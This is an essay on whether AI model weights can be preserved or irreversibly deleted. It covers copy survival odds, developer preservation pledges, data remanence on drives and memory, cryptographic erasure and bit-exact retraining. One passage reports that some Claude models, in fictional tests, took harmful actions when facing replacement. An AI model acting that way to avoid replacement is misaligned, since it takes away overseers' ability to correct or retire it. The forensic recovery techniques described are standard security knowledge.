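Each copy faces the same risk in every row, but the model is eight times as likely to survive in the first row as in the last, where ten copies give it no better chance of survival than one.

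For someone who wants to keep a model, the main danger is a single event that destroys every copy. Suppose each of ten copies has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten that year is about one in ten trillion. But if all ten are in one building with a 1% chance of burning down that year, the chance of losing them all is about 1%. An eleventh copy in the same building would barely change that, whereas one in another city would reduce it to about 0.05%.

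A leaked copy is a backup that the developer didn't choose to make. Suppose a developer destroys all ten of its own copies, but a stranger has an eleventh and is equally likely to keep or discard it. The model then has a 50% chance of surviving. If a thousand strangers have copies, and each independently has a 99% chance of discarding theirs within ten years, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000.

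That last figure assumes that copies are lost independently, which is doubtful here too. Many people keep a model because it is the best they can run, and they all lose that reason when a better one comes out. A more serious problem for anyone trying to delete a model is that the calculation requires the number of copies. A company may know how many it made, but nobody knows how many people still have LLaMA on an old hard drive.

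### What developers have promised

Anthropic's pledge of November 2025 covers publicly released models and every model that the company deploys for significant internal use from then on. It doesn't mention training checkpoints, or experimental models that were never deployed in either way. Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons, because in tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The company hopes that models will find retirement less troubling if it handles the process with more care.

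In a document on the character and values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic pledges to keep the weights "except in extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete them. Such a duty could well apply to a model that had broken the law or used data illegally. A dangerous model might be another extreme case. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, argues that the company should not have made the promise, because it might discover after release that a model could help someone build biological weapons, and a thief might then steal the stored weights.

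Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed Anthropic's pledge to keep model weights for the lifetime of the company, but pointed out that this makes each model's survival depend on the company's. He suggested arranging for someone else to take over the files if Anthropic closed. Anthropic's document on Claude's values says that the company will try to find a way to preserve the weights even then, but doesn't name anyone who would do so. Neither text says how many copies Anthropic keeps or whether they are in different places, which matters more to the weights' survival than the promise does.

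Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than keeping the model in service. Mowshowitz explains that a company offering an old model has to keep it compatible with systems that change around it, and either pay for machines that sit idle between requests or make users wait while one starts up. Anthropic kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, in service. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but left it available to paying users of its website and to developers who ask for access. It made no such promise for other models. When it retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026, its standing commitment was only to keep the weights, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* (2026) compares to boxing up discontinued products in a warehouse.

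OpenAI has said less about what happens to the weights of its retired models. When it took GPT-4 out of ChatGPT at the end of April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive to give to historians one day. This was an informal remark about one model, not a policy. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew a later model, GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users after they complained. It could do so only because it still had the weights. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 but left it available to developers for the time being, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights after retirement.

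Google does not appear to have made a public pledge like Anthropic's, and in November 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories. Publishing the weights also preserves a model. Elon Musk's xAI did this with Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after newer models had replaced it. Mowshowitz thinks it unreasonable to ask the same of Anthropic, because the files would reveal trade secrets. A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up the ability to delete the model, so it has to be confident that it will never want to.

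### Running an old file

A company that keeps its promise for thirty years must still be able to run the file. Hard drives fail within years and magnetic tape within decades, so someone has to keep copying the weights to new equipment and checking the hash each time. If the company encrypted the file, it also has to keep the key for as long as the file.

To use the file, a programmer has to know how many bits each number takes up, how the numbers form tables, and where each table belongs in the architecture. Safetensors, a common format for weights, stores the first two in a short header at the start of the file. The rest comes from the configuration files and the inference code, which needs particular software libraries, drivers and chips that change every few years. A programmer in 2060 could write new inference code, but the new machine might round its sums differently. The model would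 then occasionally give a different answer than it did in 2026, even though its weights were the same.

The tokenizer would be harder to replace, because its numbering is arbitrary. A description of the architecture doesn't show that token 4,812, say, stands for "river". Without the tokenizer's table, a user would see only numbers going in and out. A patient researcher might still reconstruct the table by studying which numbers tend to follow which, as codebreakers do with a cipher. The model could generate as much sample output as needed.

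A model's weights don't contain everything that shaped its behaviour. Companies put their own instructions at the start of each conversation and connect the model to filters and search tools, so someone with only the weights of the first ChatGPT model would get different answers from those users saw in 2022. Size is also an obstacle for now. According to the essay on vale.rocks, ordinary computers would probably struggle to run retired commercial models even if the companies published them, although faster and cheaper machines should ease this in time.

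The restoration of ELIZA, an early chatbot, gives an idea of the work involved. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s for the IBM 7094 computer, and the original code was missing for decades. Researchers found a printout among his papers and got the program running again in December 2024, on software that imitates the 7094 and its operating system. They had to correct parts of the code and write some functions that had not survived. They could do this because a programmer can read ELIZA's code and see what is missing, whereas nobody can spot a wrong number in a table of weights by looking at it.

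## Traces left on storage, and encrypted copies whose key is destroyed

Even if a developer finds and erases every copy of a model, traces can remain on the storage devices. How much anyone could recover from those traces depends on the device and on what the developer did to it.

### What a delete command does

An operating system's file system divides a disk into blocks, often of 4,096 bytes, and keeps an index of which blocks belong to each file and which are free. Open-1B's weights would fill about 786,000 such blocks. When someone deletes the weights file, the file system removes its name from the index and marks its blocks as free. It leaves their contents in place because changing the index takes a moment, while overwriting 3.2 gigabytes takes much longer. On a disk with plenty of room, months may pass before the system reuses those blocks.

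Recovery programs take advantage of this delay. If enough of the index survives, they follow it to the old blocks. Otherwise, they search the disk for the patterns that begin particular kinds of file. A safetensors file would be easy to find this way because its header lists the model's tables in plain text. Putting its blocks back in order would be harder if the file system had scattered them around the disk, since one stretch of weights looks much like another.

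Anyone who wants the data gone sooner can overwrite the blocks before freeing them. For many years, it was an open question whether a laboratory could still read the overwritten data on a magnetic disk.

### Overwritten magnetic disks

A hard disk records bits as a pattern of magnetisation along narrow circular tracks. The drive converts the signal it reads from the disk into ones and zeros, but the signal itself varies continuously, and overwritten data might affect it in two ways. The write head may not return to exactly the same line, which would leave a sliver of the old track at the edge. The strength of the new magnetisation may also depend slightly on what was there before.

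Crawford (2021), in a newsletter on the history of computing, describes a 1987 master's thesis by Venugopal Veeravali, who connected a spectrum analyser to the read head of a disk drive and reconstructed the contents of an erased disk with some degree of confidence. Gutmann's *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory* (1996) surveyed ways to recover erased data and proposed a defence. Its best-known recommendation, which many erasure programs adopted, was to overwrite the data 35 times, with patterns chosen to disturb each of the encoding methods that drives used at the time.

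No evidence has appeared that anyone could read overwritten data on a practical scale. NBER's *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?* reports a search for a laboratory that offered the service, which found none. Only one data recovery firm, in Britain, implied in its marketing that it could do this, and it didn't answer an email. Better microscopes had not obviously helped, because manufacturers had packed data more densely over the same years. Forensics Wiki's *Recovering Overwritten Data* adds that individual modern drives differ a great deal and manufacturers exploit the differences to fit in more data, so a method worked out on one drive may fail on the next.

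In December 2008 Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar presented a paper meant to settle whether overwritten data can be recovered. They used a magnetic force microscope, which senses magnetisation with a very fine tip, to look for traces of the earlier data. Wright had reported two of the results on a mailing list that October. The chance of reading an overwritten bit correctly was 92% at best, and 49% on a modern drive, which is no better than guessing. He concluded that even at 92% the recovered data would be useless.

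He was right about exact copies. At 92% per bit, a 16-bit weight has a 0.92^16 chance of being entirely correct, or about 26%. Open-1B's file would contain some 2 billion wrong bits, and the chance of getting all 26 billion right is 1 in a number with more than 900 million digits. No amount of calculation could determine the weights from a single reading either, because each bit read with 92% reliability still has about 0.40 bits of uncertainty. The last seven bits of each weight in the usual 16-bit format are close to random, and they alone would leave about 4.5 billion bits of uncertainty. A reading with 49% reliability would reduce the uncertainty by less than a thousandth.

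In *51% can be enough* (Security Basics mailing list, 2008), Alexander Klimov objected that a success rate only slightly above chance may be enough when a disk has held many backup copies of the same document. This applies to weights, because developers store many identical copies. If an investigator had 35 overwritten copies of Open-1B and could read each bit with 92% accuracy and independent errors, taking the majority value for each bit would leave less than one wrong bit on average in the whole file. At 51% accuracy, the same approach would need about 100,000 copies. Training checkpoints wouldn't work as extra copies, because each differs from the next in exactly the digits that are hardest to recover.

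Nobody has publicly come close to this, and the 49% figure suggests that on a modern drive there is nothing to combine. A single complete overwrite of a working hard disk therefore probably destroys the information. The main exceptions are sectors the drive had already retired as faulty, which ordinary write commands no longer reach.

### Solid-state drives

Solid-state drives and USB sticks store data as electric charge in flash memory. Overwriting works much less well on them, because the drive rarely writes new data where the old data was.

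Flash memory is divided into pages, typically of a few kilobytes, which are grouped into blocks of 64 to 256 pages. Writing to a page can only change ones to zeros, and changing them back requires erasing the whole block. When a program overwrites part of a file, the drive therefore writes the new version to an empty page and updates an internal map, and the old version remains until the drive erases its block. The drive also spreads writes evenly over the chips, a practice called wear levelling, because each block survives only a limited number of erasures. The operating system can reach only the pages the map points to, so after a program has issued a hundred overwrites of a weight, the first version may still be intact.

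Manufacturers also include more flash than they advertise, which the drive uses as working space. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of flash, of which the user can reach 900. The remaining 124 gigabytes could hold 38 copies of Open-1B that no ordinary command would reach.

In the most thorough public test, *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues filled drives with a recognisable pattern, tried to erase it, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Their equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200. In one trial they wrote 1,000 small files to a drive and found up to 16 old copies of some of them.

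An ordinary delete left between 4% and 91% of a file on the solid-state drives, depending on the drive and its recent activity, and over 99% on a USB stick. Thirteen published methods for overwriting a single file, including several government standards, all failed to erase it completely. They typically left 4% to 75% of the contents on the solid-state drives. Gutmann's 35-pass method left only 1% to 4% on those drives, but 72% on the USB stick. On one drive, overwriting the free space 100 times still left at least 79% of the deleted files.

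Methods that treat the whole drive worked better. Two complete overwrites were usually enough, although one drive still had about a gigabyte of the original data after 20. Degaussing, which wipes a hard disk with a strong magnetic field, had no effect on flash chips because they don't store data magnetically. Most drives also have a built-in erase command, and eight of the 12 that the team collected reported support for it. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the team couldn't check the result by reading the chips. Of the other seven, only four erased reliably. The worst drive reported success but left all the data in place, and the team could still open the file system.

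These results are 15 years old. Drives now commonly support better erase commands, and operating systems routinely send them a signal identifying the blocks a deleted file has freed, so the drives can erase those blocks when idle. Wei and colleagues noted that an early version of that signal had no reliable effect on security, and public tests of newer drives on the same scale are hard to find. Researchers have also proposed drives that would erase single files properly. Liu and Aghaei Khouzani (2017) designed one that either erases a block or destroys an encryption key, depending on which has less overhead at the time. In simulated workloads, it had 71% less overhead than erasing alone and 37% less than encryption alone.

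### Main memory and GPU memory

A running model's weights are in a computer's main memory or, more often, in the memory of its GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. Both normally use DRAM, which holds each bit as a small charge that leaks away unless the chip refreshes it many times a second. When the power goes off, the contents fade within seconds or minutes at room temperature, and much more slowly if someone cools the chips first. Wei and colleagues mention "cold boot" attacks that have recovered data from DRAM after shutdown. The attacker usually chills the memory modules, then either restarts the machine with a small program of their own or moves the modules to another computer, and copies what is left.

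Removing the memory chips to read them is harder with the GPUs that run large models, because the chips usually sit in the same package as the processor and can't be unplugged. A large model is also split across several GPUs, so each one holds only part of it. An attacker has a few minutes at best to recover the data. After an ordinary shutdown, it is reasonable to treat the copy in memory as gone by the next morning.

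Memory can also leak while the power is on, if one program reads data that another left behind. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits showed this for a small, fast area of memory on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, and used it to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. The leak exposed conversations rather than the model's weights, but as with a deleted file, the system had released the space without clearing it.

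### What the standards ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known guidance on erasing storage devices. The current edition, from September 2025, replaced one from 2014. The July 2025 draft, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, defines three levels of erasure. "Clearing" a device means overwriting everything the user can reach, or resetting it to factory settings, which protects against someone who uses the device's normal connection. "Purging" makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory but leaves the device potentially usable. "Destroying" makes recovery equally infeasible and also makes the device useless for storage.

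The draft advises against repeated overwriting because it adds very little protection, and recommends a purge or physical destruction instead. Shredding and grinding are acceptable only for the least sensitive data, because storage has become so dense. A modern hard disk packs around a trillion bits into a square inch, so a fragment 2 millimetres across could hold nearly 800 megabytes on one side, about a quarter of Open-1B. Reading it would take a very well-equipped laboratory. Burning or melting the device leaves no such fragments.

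According to NIST's 2025 announcement of the final edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* now leaves most technical instructions to IEEE 2883, an industry standard for erasing particular types of device. The guidance defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Because this definition depends on effort, a device can meet it while still containing enough evidence to determine every weight. The remaining evidence rarely matters to the organisations NIST advises, which worry about particular adversaries, but it does matter to whether a model is gone for good.

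### How much of a file has to survive

Partial recovery usually yields either perfect data with some blocks missing or complete data with scattered errors. Drives add check bits to every block to correct a few errors, so someone reading a damaged drive through its own electronics mostly sees missing blocks. Scattered errors are more typical of methods that bypass those electronics, such as microscopy or a cold boot attack.

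Losing one block usually does limited damage to a model's behaviour. Erasing a one-megabyte flash block removes about 524,000 of Open-1B's weights, or 0.03% of them. If someone set the missing weights to zero, the model would probably work about as well as before, or could be repaired with some extra training. However, some language models have a handful of unusually large weights whose loss would wreck their output.

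Some bit errors do more harm than others. Most language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the first bit gives the weight's sign, the next eight its scale and the last seven its digits. For a weight of 0.01, an error in the last bit changes the value by 0.6%, while an error in the first scale bit changes it to roughly 3 × 10^36. A single weight that large can ruin every answer the model gives. Such errors are easy to find and repair, however, because the first scale bit is always zero for weights smaller than 2, as nearly all of them are. Small errors are hard to find but usually do little harm to the model's behaviour.

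If 8% of the bits were wrong, more than half the weights would have the wrong sign or scale, and repairing only the obvious cases would probably not produce a usable model. If 0.1% were wrong, as might happen with chilled memory, fewer than one weight in a hundred would have such an error, and the model might well work after repair. A developer trying to destroy a dangerous model therefore can't assume that a partial erasure has succeeded.

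Recovering the file bit for bit is much harder. A surviving hash lets someone test guesses about the missing data, but this works only for small gaps. Four missing 16-bit weights have about 18 billion billion possible combined values. A large group of machines could try them all if the gap came at the end of the file, where each test requires only a little hashing. Eight missing weights already have too many possible values for anyone to search, and one missing flash block leaves millions of bits unknown. Scattered errors become impractical to correct just as quickly. If one bit is wrong in an unknown position, there are 26 billion positions to try, which might take a few thousand processor cores several months. An error rate of 0.1% leaves almost 300 million bits of uncertainty.

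### Destroying the key

Unlike these methods, cryptographic erasure doesn't have to deal with every block of a file. The owner encrypts the data before storing it, and later destroys the key while leaving the encrypted data, or ciphertext, in place. Many drives encrypt everything they store with their own key, so that they can erase themselves in a fraction of a second by replacing it. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that cryptographic erasure may be the only way to purge data in the cloud, because the customer has no access to the physical disks.

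Destroying the key means erasing 32 bytes instead of terabytes, but it works only if those 32 bytes were the only way to read the data. The draft warns against relying on this method if anyone stored sensitive data on the device before turning encryption on. It also warns about copies of the key in backups or with a third party that holds it for safekeeping. Drives often encrypt the key itself with a second, "wrapping" key, and the owner has to destroy enough of this chain that nobody can recover the original key. A key kept in five places has to be erased from all five, and, as with copies of the weights, each extra copy raises the chance that one survives.

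Some drives also have more than one key. The revised IEEE 1619, a standard for encrypting storage, limits how much data a single key may protect. According to Suhler (2024), a presentation for the chipmaker Kioxia, the mandatory limit is about 256 terabytes, but an optional stricter limit is about one terabyte, so a 32-terabyte drive would need 32 keys. Under the stricter limit, Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would need at least two keys. If an erase command missed one of them, up to 70% of the file would stay readable.

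Wei and colleagues were sceptical of erasing a drive by destroying its encryption key, because the method depends on the drive's maker having written the erase command correctly, and several makers whose drives they tested had not. They also could not verify the erasure by dismantling the drive, since an encrypted chip looks the same whether or not a copy of the key survives somewhere on the device. They preferred to destroy the key and then erase every block, so that inspectors can at least confirm that the blocks were erased.

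If all that remains of a model is a perfect copy of its ciphertext, the weights still exist in the information-theoretic sense if exactly one key could have produced that ciphertext from a plausible file.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how to answer this in the 1940s. As with the alphabet cipher, a longer ciphertext leaves fewer wrong keys that produce anything plausible. A wrong key turns the ciphertext into a random-looking string of bits. How quickly a longer ciphertext rules out wrong keys depends on the data's redundancy, the predictable share that a compression program could remove.

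Model weights contain a good deal of redundancy. DFloat11, a 2025 lossless compression format for language models, shrinks bfloat16 weights by about 30%, to roughly 11 bits each. Nearly all the saving comes from the eight bits that record each weight's scale. Most weights are of similar size, so those eight bits carry only two or three bits of information.

If 30% of the data is redundant, a random string of n bits has about a 1 in 2^(0.3n) chance of looking like weights. There are 2^256 possible keys of 256 bits, so the expected number of wrong keys that still give plausible weights is about

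2^256 × 2^(−0.3n) = 2^(256 − 0.3n).

This falls to one when 0.3n equals 256. Shannon called that length the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D = 256 / 0.3 ≈ 853 bits,

where H(K) is the entropy of the key in bits and D is the redundancy per bit of data. That is 107 bytes, or 53 weights. With 1,000 bits of ciphertext, the chance that any wrong key passes is about 1 in 18 trillion, and Open-1B's file has 26 billion.

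This holds even if the compression figure is inaccurate. If the weights compressed by only 1%, the unicity distance would be 25,600 bits, or about three kilobytes. Drives commonly use an encryption mode that needs two keys, which doubles H(K) to 512 bits and, at the original compression figure, the distance to about 1,700 bits. In practice, less ciphertext would be enough, because the header of a weights file is almost entirely predictable to someone who knows the model's architecture.

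The estimate is an average, so short messages can be exceptions. The five-letter ciphertext that decodes to both "cheer" and "jolly" is longer than its cipher's unicity distance, which is under two letters if one assumes the redundancy of long English passages. A single word is much less predictable than a passage, so two words sometimes fit the same ciphertext. Such a coincidence could not plausibly occur with billions of bits of weights.

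An encrypted file whose key has been destroyed is therefore still fully determined by the surviving evidence. The remaining uncertainty about the weights, H(W|E), is effectively zero, as it would be if the file itself were locked in a box. Under Merkle's inference clause, a mind stored this way would not be dead.

### The cost of trying every key

The encryption is very strong, however. We can estimate the least energy needed to try every 256-bit key from thermodynamics, without assuming anything about future computers. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Space is at about 3 K, and a computer colder than that would need energy to cool it. At 3 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−23 joules per bit.

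Assume, very generously, that testing a key costs only one erased bit. Then trying them all would take

2^256 × 2.9 × 10^−23 ≈ 3 × 10^54 joules.

The Sun emits about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year. It would take roughly 275 billion billion years to emit enough energy to try every key, some 20 billion times the age of the universe. On average, a searcher would find the key halfway through, which only halves that time.

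The calculation has a gap because Landauer's principle applies only to computations that erase information. A reversible computer, which undoes each intermediate step, could in theory use less energy. Nobody has built one on any useful scale, and it would still have to perform an impossible number of steps. A billion billion machines, each testing a billion billion keys a second, would need about 4 × 10^33 years to complete an ordinary search.

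These figures assume that the key was chosen at random from all 2^256 possibilities. This is also why the formula for unicity distance uses the key's entropy instead of its length. Between 2006 and 2008, a bug in the Debian version of Linux left its key generator with only 32,768 possible outcomes for a given type of key, whatever the key's length. If someone had encrypted a model with a key from that generator, a laptop could have tried every possible key. A key derived from a short password would have a similar weakness.

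A large quantum computer would make the search easier. An algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 finds the right key among N candidates in about 0.8 × √N steps, so a 256-bit key needs about 2.7 × 10^38 steps. By Landauer's measure, the minimum energy falls to about what a large nuclear reactor generates in three months, so energy no longer rules out the search. Time still rules it out, because at a billion steps a second, far beyond what any present machine can do, the search would take more than 8 × 10^21 years. Splitting the work among a million machines would cut that time only by a factor of a thousand.

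According to BitRaser's *NIST 800 88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, a summary by a company that sells erasure software, the final NIST edition requires at least 128 bits of security for cryptographic erasure. A 128-bit key is ample against ordinary computers, but a quantum computer running at the same billion steps a second could find it in about 460 years, and 10,000 of them working together could find it in about five. No such machine exists or is close, but a developer who wants a dangerous model to stay deleted for a century has reason to use a longer key.

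A flaw in the cipher would be more serious than a faster machine, because it might offer a shortcut that makes the number of possible keys irrelevant. The standard cipher, AES, has withstood more than two decades of public attack, though no one has proved it secure. Its predecessor, DES, which the US government adopted in 1977, had keys of only 56 bits, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found one in under three days. Breaking a cipher would also expose ciphertext copied years earlier. If a thief copied a model's ciphertext in 2026 and someone broke the cipher in 2060, the thief could read weights that the developer had thought were gone for 34 years.

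### A key as long as the file

With one kind of encryption, the one-time pad, destroying the key does destroy the information. The key is a string of random bits as long as the message, and it is used for only one message. Encryption compares each bit of the message with the corresponding bit of the key and writes 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Repeating the operation on the result with the same key restores the message.

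The eight-weight model, 1100 1001 0111 0001, can serve as the example again. Encrypting it with the pad 0110 1010 1100 0111 gives the ciphertext 1010 0011 1011 0110. If the developer destroys the pad, someone with the ciphertext can try all 65,536 pads, but they will produce every possible 16-bit file exactly once. The pad 1010 0011 1011 0110 would give a model with all its weights at zero, and the ciphertext provides no reason to prefer any other file to that one. All 16 bits remain unknown, as they would if the ciphertext had never existed. If the developer also overlooked the 4-bit checksum, 4,096 files would remain possible, the same number as with the checksum alone.

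The key of a one-time pad has as much entropy as the file has bits. By Shannon's formula, if the file is 30% redundant, the unicity distance (the amount of ciphertext needed to determine the key) is more than three times the file's length. The ciphertext is only as long as the file, so it is never enough. Trying every key, even with unlimited energy and a quantum computer, would produce every possible file of that length without showing which one was encrypted.

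The guarantee depends on the pad being truly random. If a program generated it from a 256-bit seed, as most encryption software in effect does, anyone could in principle search for the seed, and the deletion would be no stronger than ordinary cryptographic erasure. A truly random pad for Kimi K3 would take up 1.56 terabytes, and erasing it thoroughly would be as hard as erasing the model. The advantage is that the pad and the encrypted model can be kept on separate devices, each holding only random bits, and destroying either device is enough to make the model unrecoverable.

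### Which grade each method reaches

Each grade in the table is for a single copy, assuming the method worked as intended. If another copy or the complete training recipe survives, the weights are still recoverable.

| What the developer does | What is left of the weights | Grade of irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the file normally | Often the whole file, until the space is reused | None |
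| Overwrites the file on a solid-state drive | Anything from traces to most of the file | None for the parts that remain |
| Overwrites a whole modern hard disk once | Nothing that anyone has publicly managed to read | Probably information-theoretic |
| Purges a solid-state drive with a working erase command | At most faint differences in charge | Practical, and probably information-theoretic |
| Burns or melts the device | Ash or slag | Information-theoretic, on present physics |
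| Switches off the machine's memory | Nothing after minutes at room temperature | Information-theoretic |
| Destroys a random 256-bit key | The complete ciphertext | Computational |
| Destroys a one-time pad | Ciphertext that fits every possible file | Information-theoretic |

The grades for overwriting and purging are less certain than those for encryption. They are based on laboratories failing to read anything, and a better instrument might find a signal that today's can't. After cryptographic erasure, the information certainly survives, and the only uncertainty is whether anyone could ever use it.

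A developer can get both kinds of protection by destroying the key immediately and overwriting the ciphertext later, when the last backup expires. After that, no one could recover the model from those disks, even by breaking the cipher with a quantum computer or some other method. But anyone who had copied the ciphertext before it was overwritten could still recover the model if the cipher were broken.

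## Retraining the same model bit for bit

If no copy or trace of a model remains on any storage device, a developer who kept the training recipe can try to retrain it. Retraining recovers the model in the strict sense only if the new weights file has the same hash as the old one. With ordinary training software, two runs of the same recipe usually produce different files.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

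Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from the left, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real training keeps about seven digits for most sums, so the discrepancies are much smaller, but they have many chances to arise, because one training step of Open-1B takes about 5 × 10^16 arithmetic operations, judging by the speeds Gensyn measured.

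GPUs change the order of addition because they work in parallel. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and then combines their partial results, and a different type of GPU splits it differently. Some programs add each partial result to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order can change between two runs on the same chip. Large models also need many GPUs, which add up their results over a network. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) divided the same model among four GPUs instead of two, and some of its predictions changed before any training.

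Software also complicates exact retraining because it often has several programs for the same calculation and picks one by timing them. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran this kind of timing test on three NVIDIA chips for nine sizes of matrix multiplication. The test picked the same program on all three chips for only three sizes. Repeating it on a single chip changed the choice for one size.

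Two chips can also disagree when they do the same sums in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues list several causes:

- Some chips calculate a × b + c with one rounding at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. In three-digit arithmetic, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 is 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two.
- An ordinary processor divides directly, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. With three digits, 30 ÷ 6 is 5, while 30 × 0.167 is 5.01.
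- Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

The same seed also gives different random numbers on NVIDIA's GPUs, Apple's GPUs and ordinary processors, because each type of chip comes with its own generator. Some training recipes use randomness in the arithmetic itself. NVIDIA's method for training with 4-bit numbers includes stochastic rounding, which rounds some values up or down at random so that tiny updates don't all vanish. Anyone repeating such a run exactly has to reproduce every random choice.

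The last common cause is the data loader, the program that supplies text to the GPUs. A conventional loader gives each GPU its own share of the documents and its own shuffle, so runs on 32 and 48 GPUs batch the text differently, even with the same seed.

### How one changed bit spreads

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested how much such differences matter. They trained an image classifier twice, controlling every source of randomness, but in one run they changed a single first-layer weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The two models' accuracy was 33.45% and 31.12% early in training, and 41.27% and 30.85% by the end of the third pass through the data. By the researchers' measure, training had magnified the original change about 260 million times.

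A small difference between two training runs grows because each step calculates its changes from the current weights. A difference in one weight slightly alters the model's predictions, which alters the next change to nearly every other weight, and so on for thousands of steps. Once fully trained, the two models usually perform about equally well, but their weights don't converge again.

Rhyner and colleagues saw the same effect in a language model. They trained it for 200 steps on an AMD chip and on an NVIDIA chip, with the same starting weights and text. With the manufacturers' ordinary 4-bit software, the model's error differed between the two runs from the first step. On web text, the gap was typically 0.75% and at most 13%. A developer who wants a bit-exact file must therefore remove every rounding difference, because a single one is enough to change the result.

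### Repeating a run on the same machines

The easiest goal is determinism, meaning that the same machines with the same configuration give the same result every time. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes this from fixing the seeds, which adds little overhead but doesn't control the order of the arithmetic. A deterministic run also needs settings that rule out programs whose results depend on timing, and those settings can slow it down.

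Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large models, has a deterministic mode that adds about 2% to the running time, according to a comparison by Rhyner and colleagues. The mode reproduces the same weights only if the developer keeps the same chip, the same number of GPUs and the same division of the model among them. A stronger guarantee can slow training more. In the same comparison, EasyScale, a system from 2023, added less than 1% when all the GPUs were of one type, but 236% on image models when the results had to match across types.

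The weaker guarantee helps with re-derivation only as long as the machines last. A developer who deletes a model in 2026 and wants it back in 2046 would need a working cluster of 20-year-old GPUs with the original software.

### Open-1B

Gensyn trained Open-1B to meet the stronger standard of cross-hardware reproducibility, in which different machines produce the same result bit for bit. It did this so that outsiders could check that the published weights came from the published recipe, but the same property would let someone recreate the weights if they were lost.

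Donaghy and colleagues made the arithmetic identical on every chip by choosing one convention for each operation. Their software library, RepOps, adds numbers in a fixed order, rounds after both the multiplication and the addition in a × b + c, and replaces tiny numbers with zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs do. Its random number generator calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on which processor generates it.

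They fixed the order of the data in a similar way. The seed determines which source supplies the next document and how each source's documents are shuffled. The program joins the documents into one long stream and cuts it into windows of 4,097 tokens. It then assigns each window to a GPU by dividing the window's number by the number of GPUs and taking the remainder. Window 110 goes to GPU 14 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 6 in a cluster of 8, but it holds the same text and belongs to the same training step in both. Other developers have begun to adopt this idea. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that keeps batches identical when the number of GPUs changes, as long as the rest of the data recipe stays the same.

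The run used 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 27.8 days, spread over 29.5 days because of failures and engineering problems. That is about 32,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $100,000 at $3 an hour. The hash recorded at each of the 80,957 steps covers the data, the weights, the optimizer's state and the proposed updates.

The main drawback of reproducibility was slower training. Ordinary PyTorch software trained the same design 6.8 times as fast on one machine with eight GPUs, and 5.2 times as fast on all 48 GPUs. Those figures leave out the hashing, which added about six seconds to each step. With hashing included, as in the real run, Open-1B trained about 6.7 times slower than it could have. The slowdown would have been greater if Gensyn hadn't done much of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers, which made its reproducible software about 1.8 times faster but slightly increased the model's error.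 Partly because training was so slow, Gensyn used only a tenth as many tokens as were used to train OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and Open-1B did worse on most of the tests that Gensyn reported.

Only part of the run has been repeated. Training had to restart six times, each time from a saved checkpoint, and it repeated steps it had already completed. The team used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched. If each restart used the newest checkpoint, it repeated fewer than 100 steps, so the total was under 600, less than 1% of the run. All the repeated steps ran on the same type of GPU.

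Donaghy and colleagues do not report repeating the whole run, which they call infeasible on a single machine. They propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. To check a step, one computer does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, adds up the results in the original order, updates the weights and compares the hash. Their software runs on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs as well as ordinary processors. A single H100 working at the speed of Gensyn's eight-GPU test would take about 15 minutes per step and 2.4 years for the whole run. The volunteers can work in any order because they can start from the published checkpoints. Someone trying to recreate a deleted model would have no checkpoints, so they would have to do every step in sequence.

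Open-1B is therefore strong evidence that a full training run can be set up for re-derivation, but weaker evidence that re-derivation works from beginning to end. Rhyner and colleagues also note that Gensyn reports no replay with a different number of devices, although the design should allow it. A full replay and a change in the number of devices could both be tested for about the cost of the original run.

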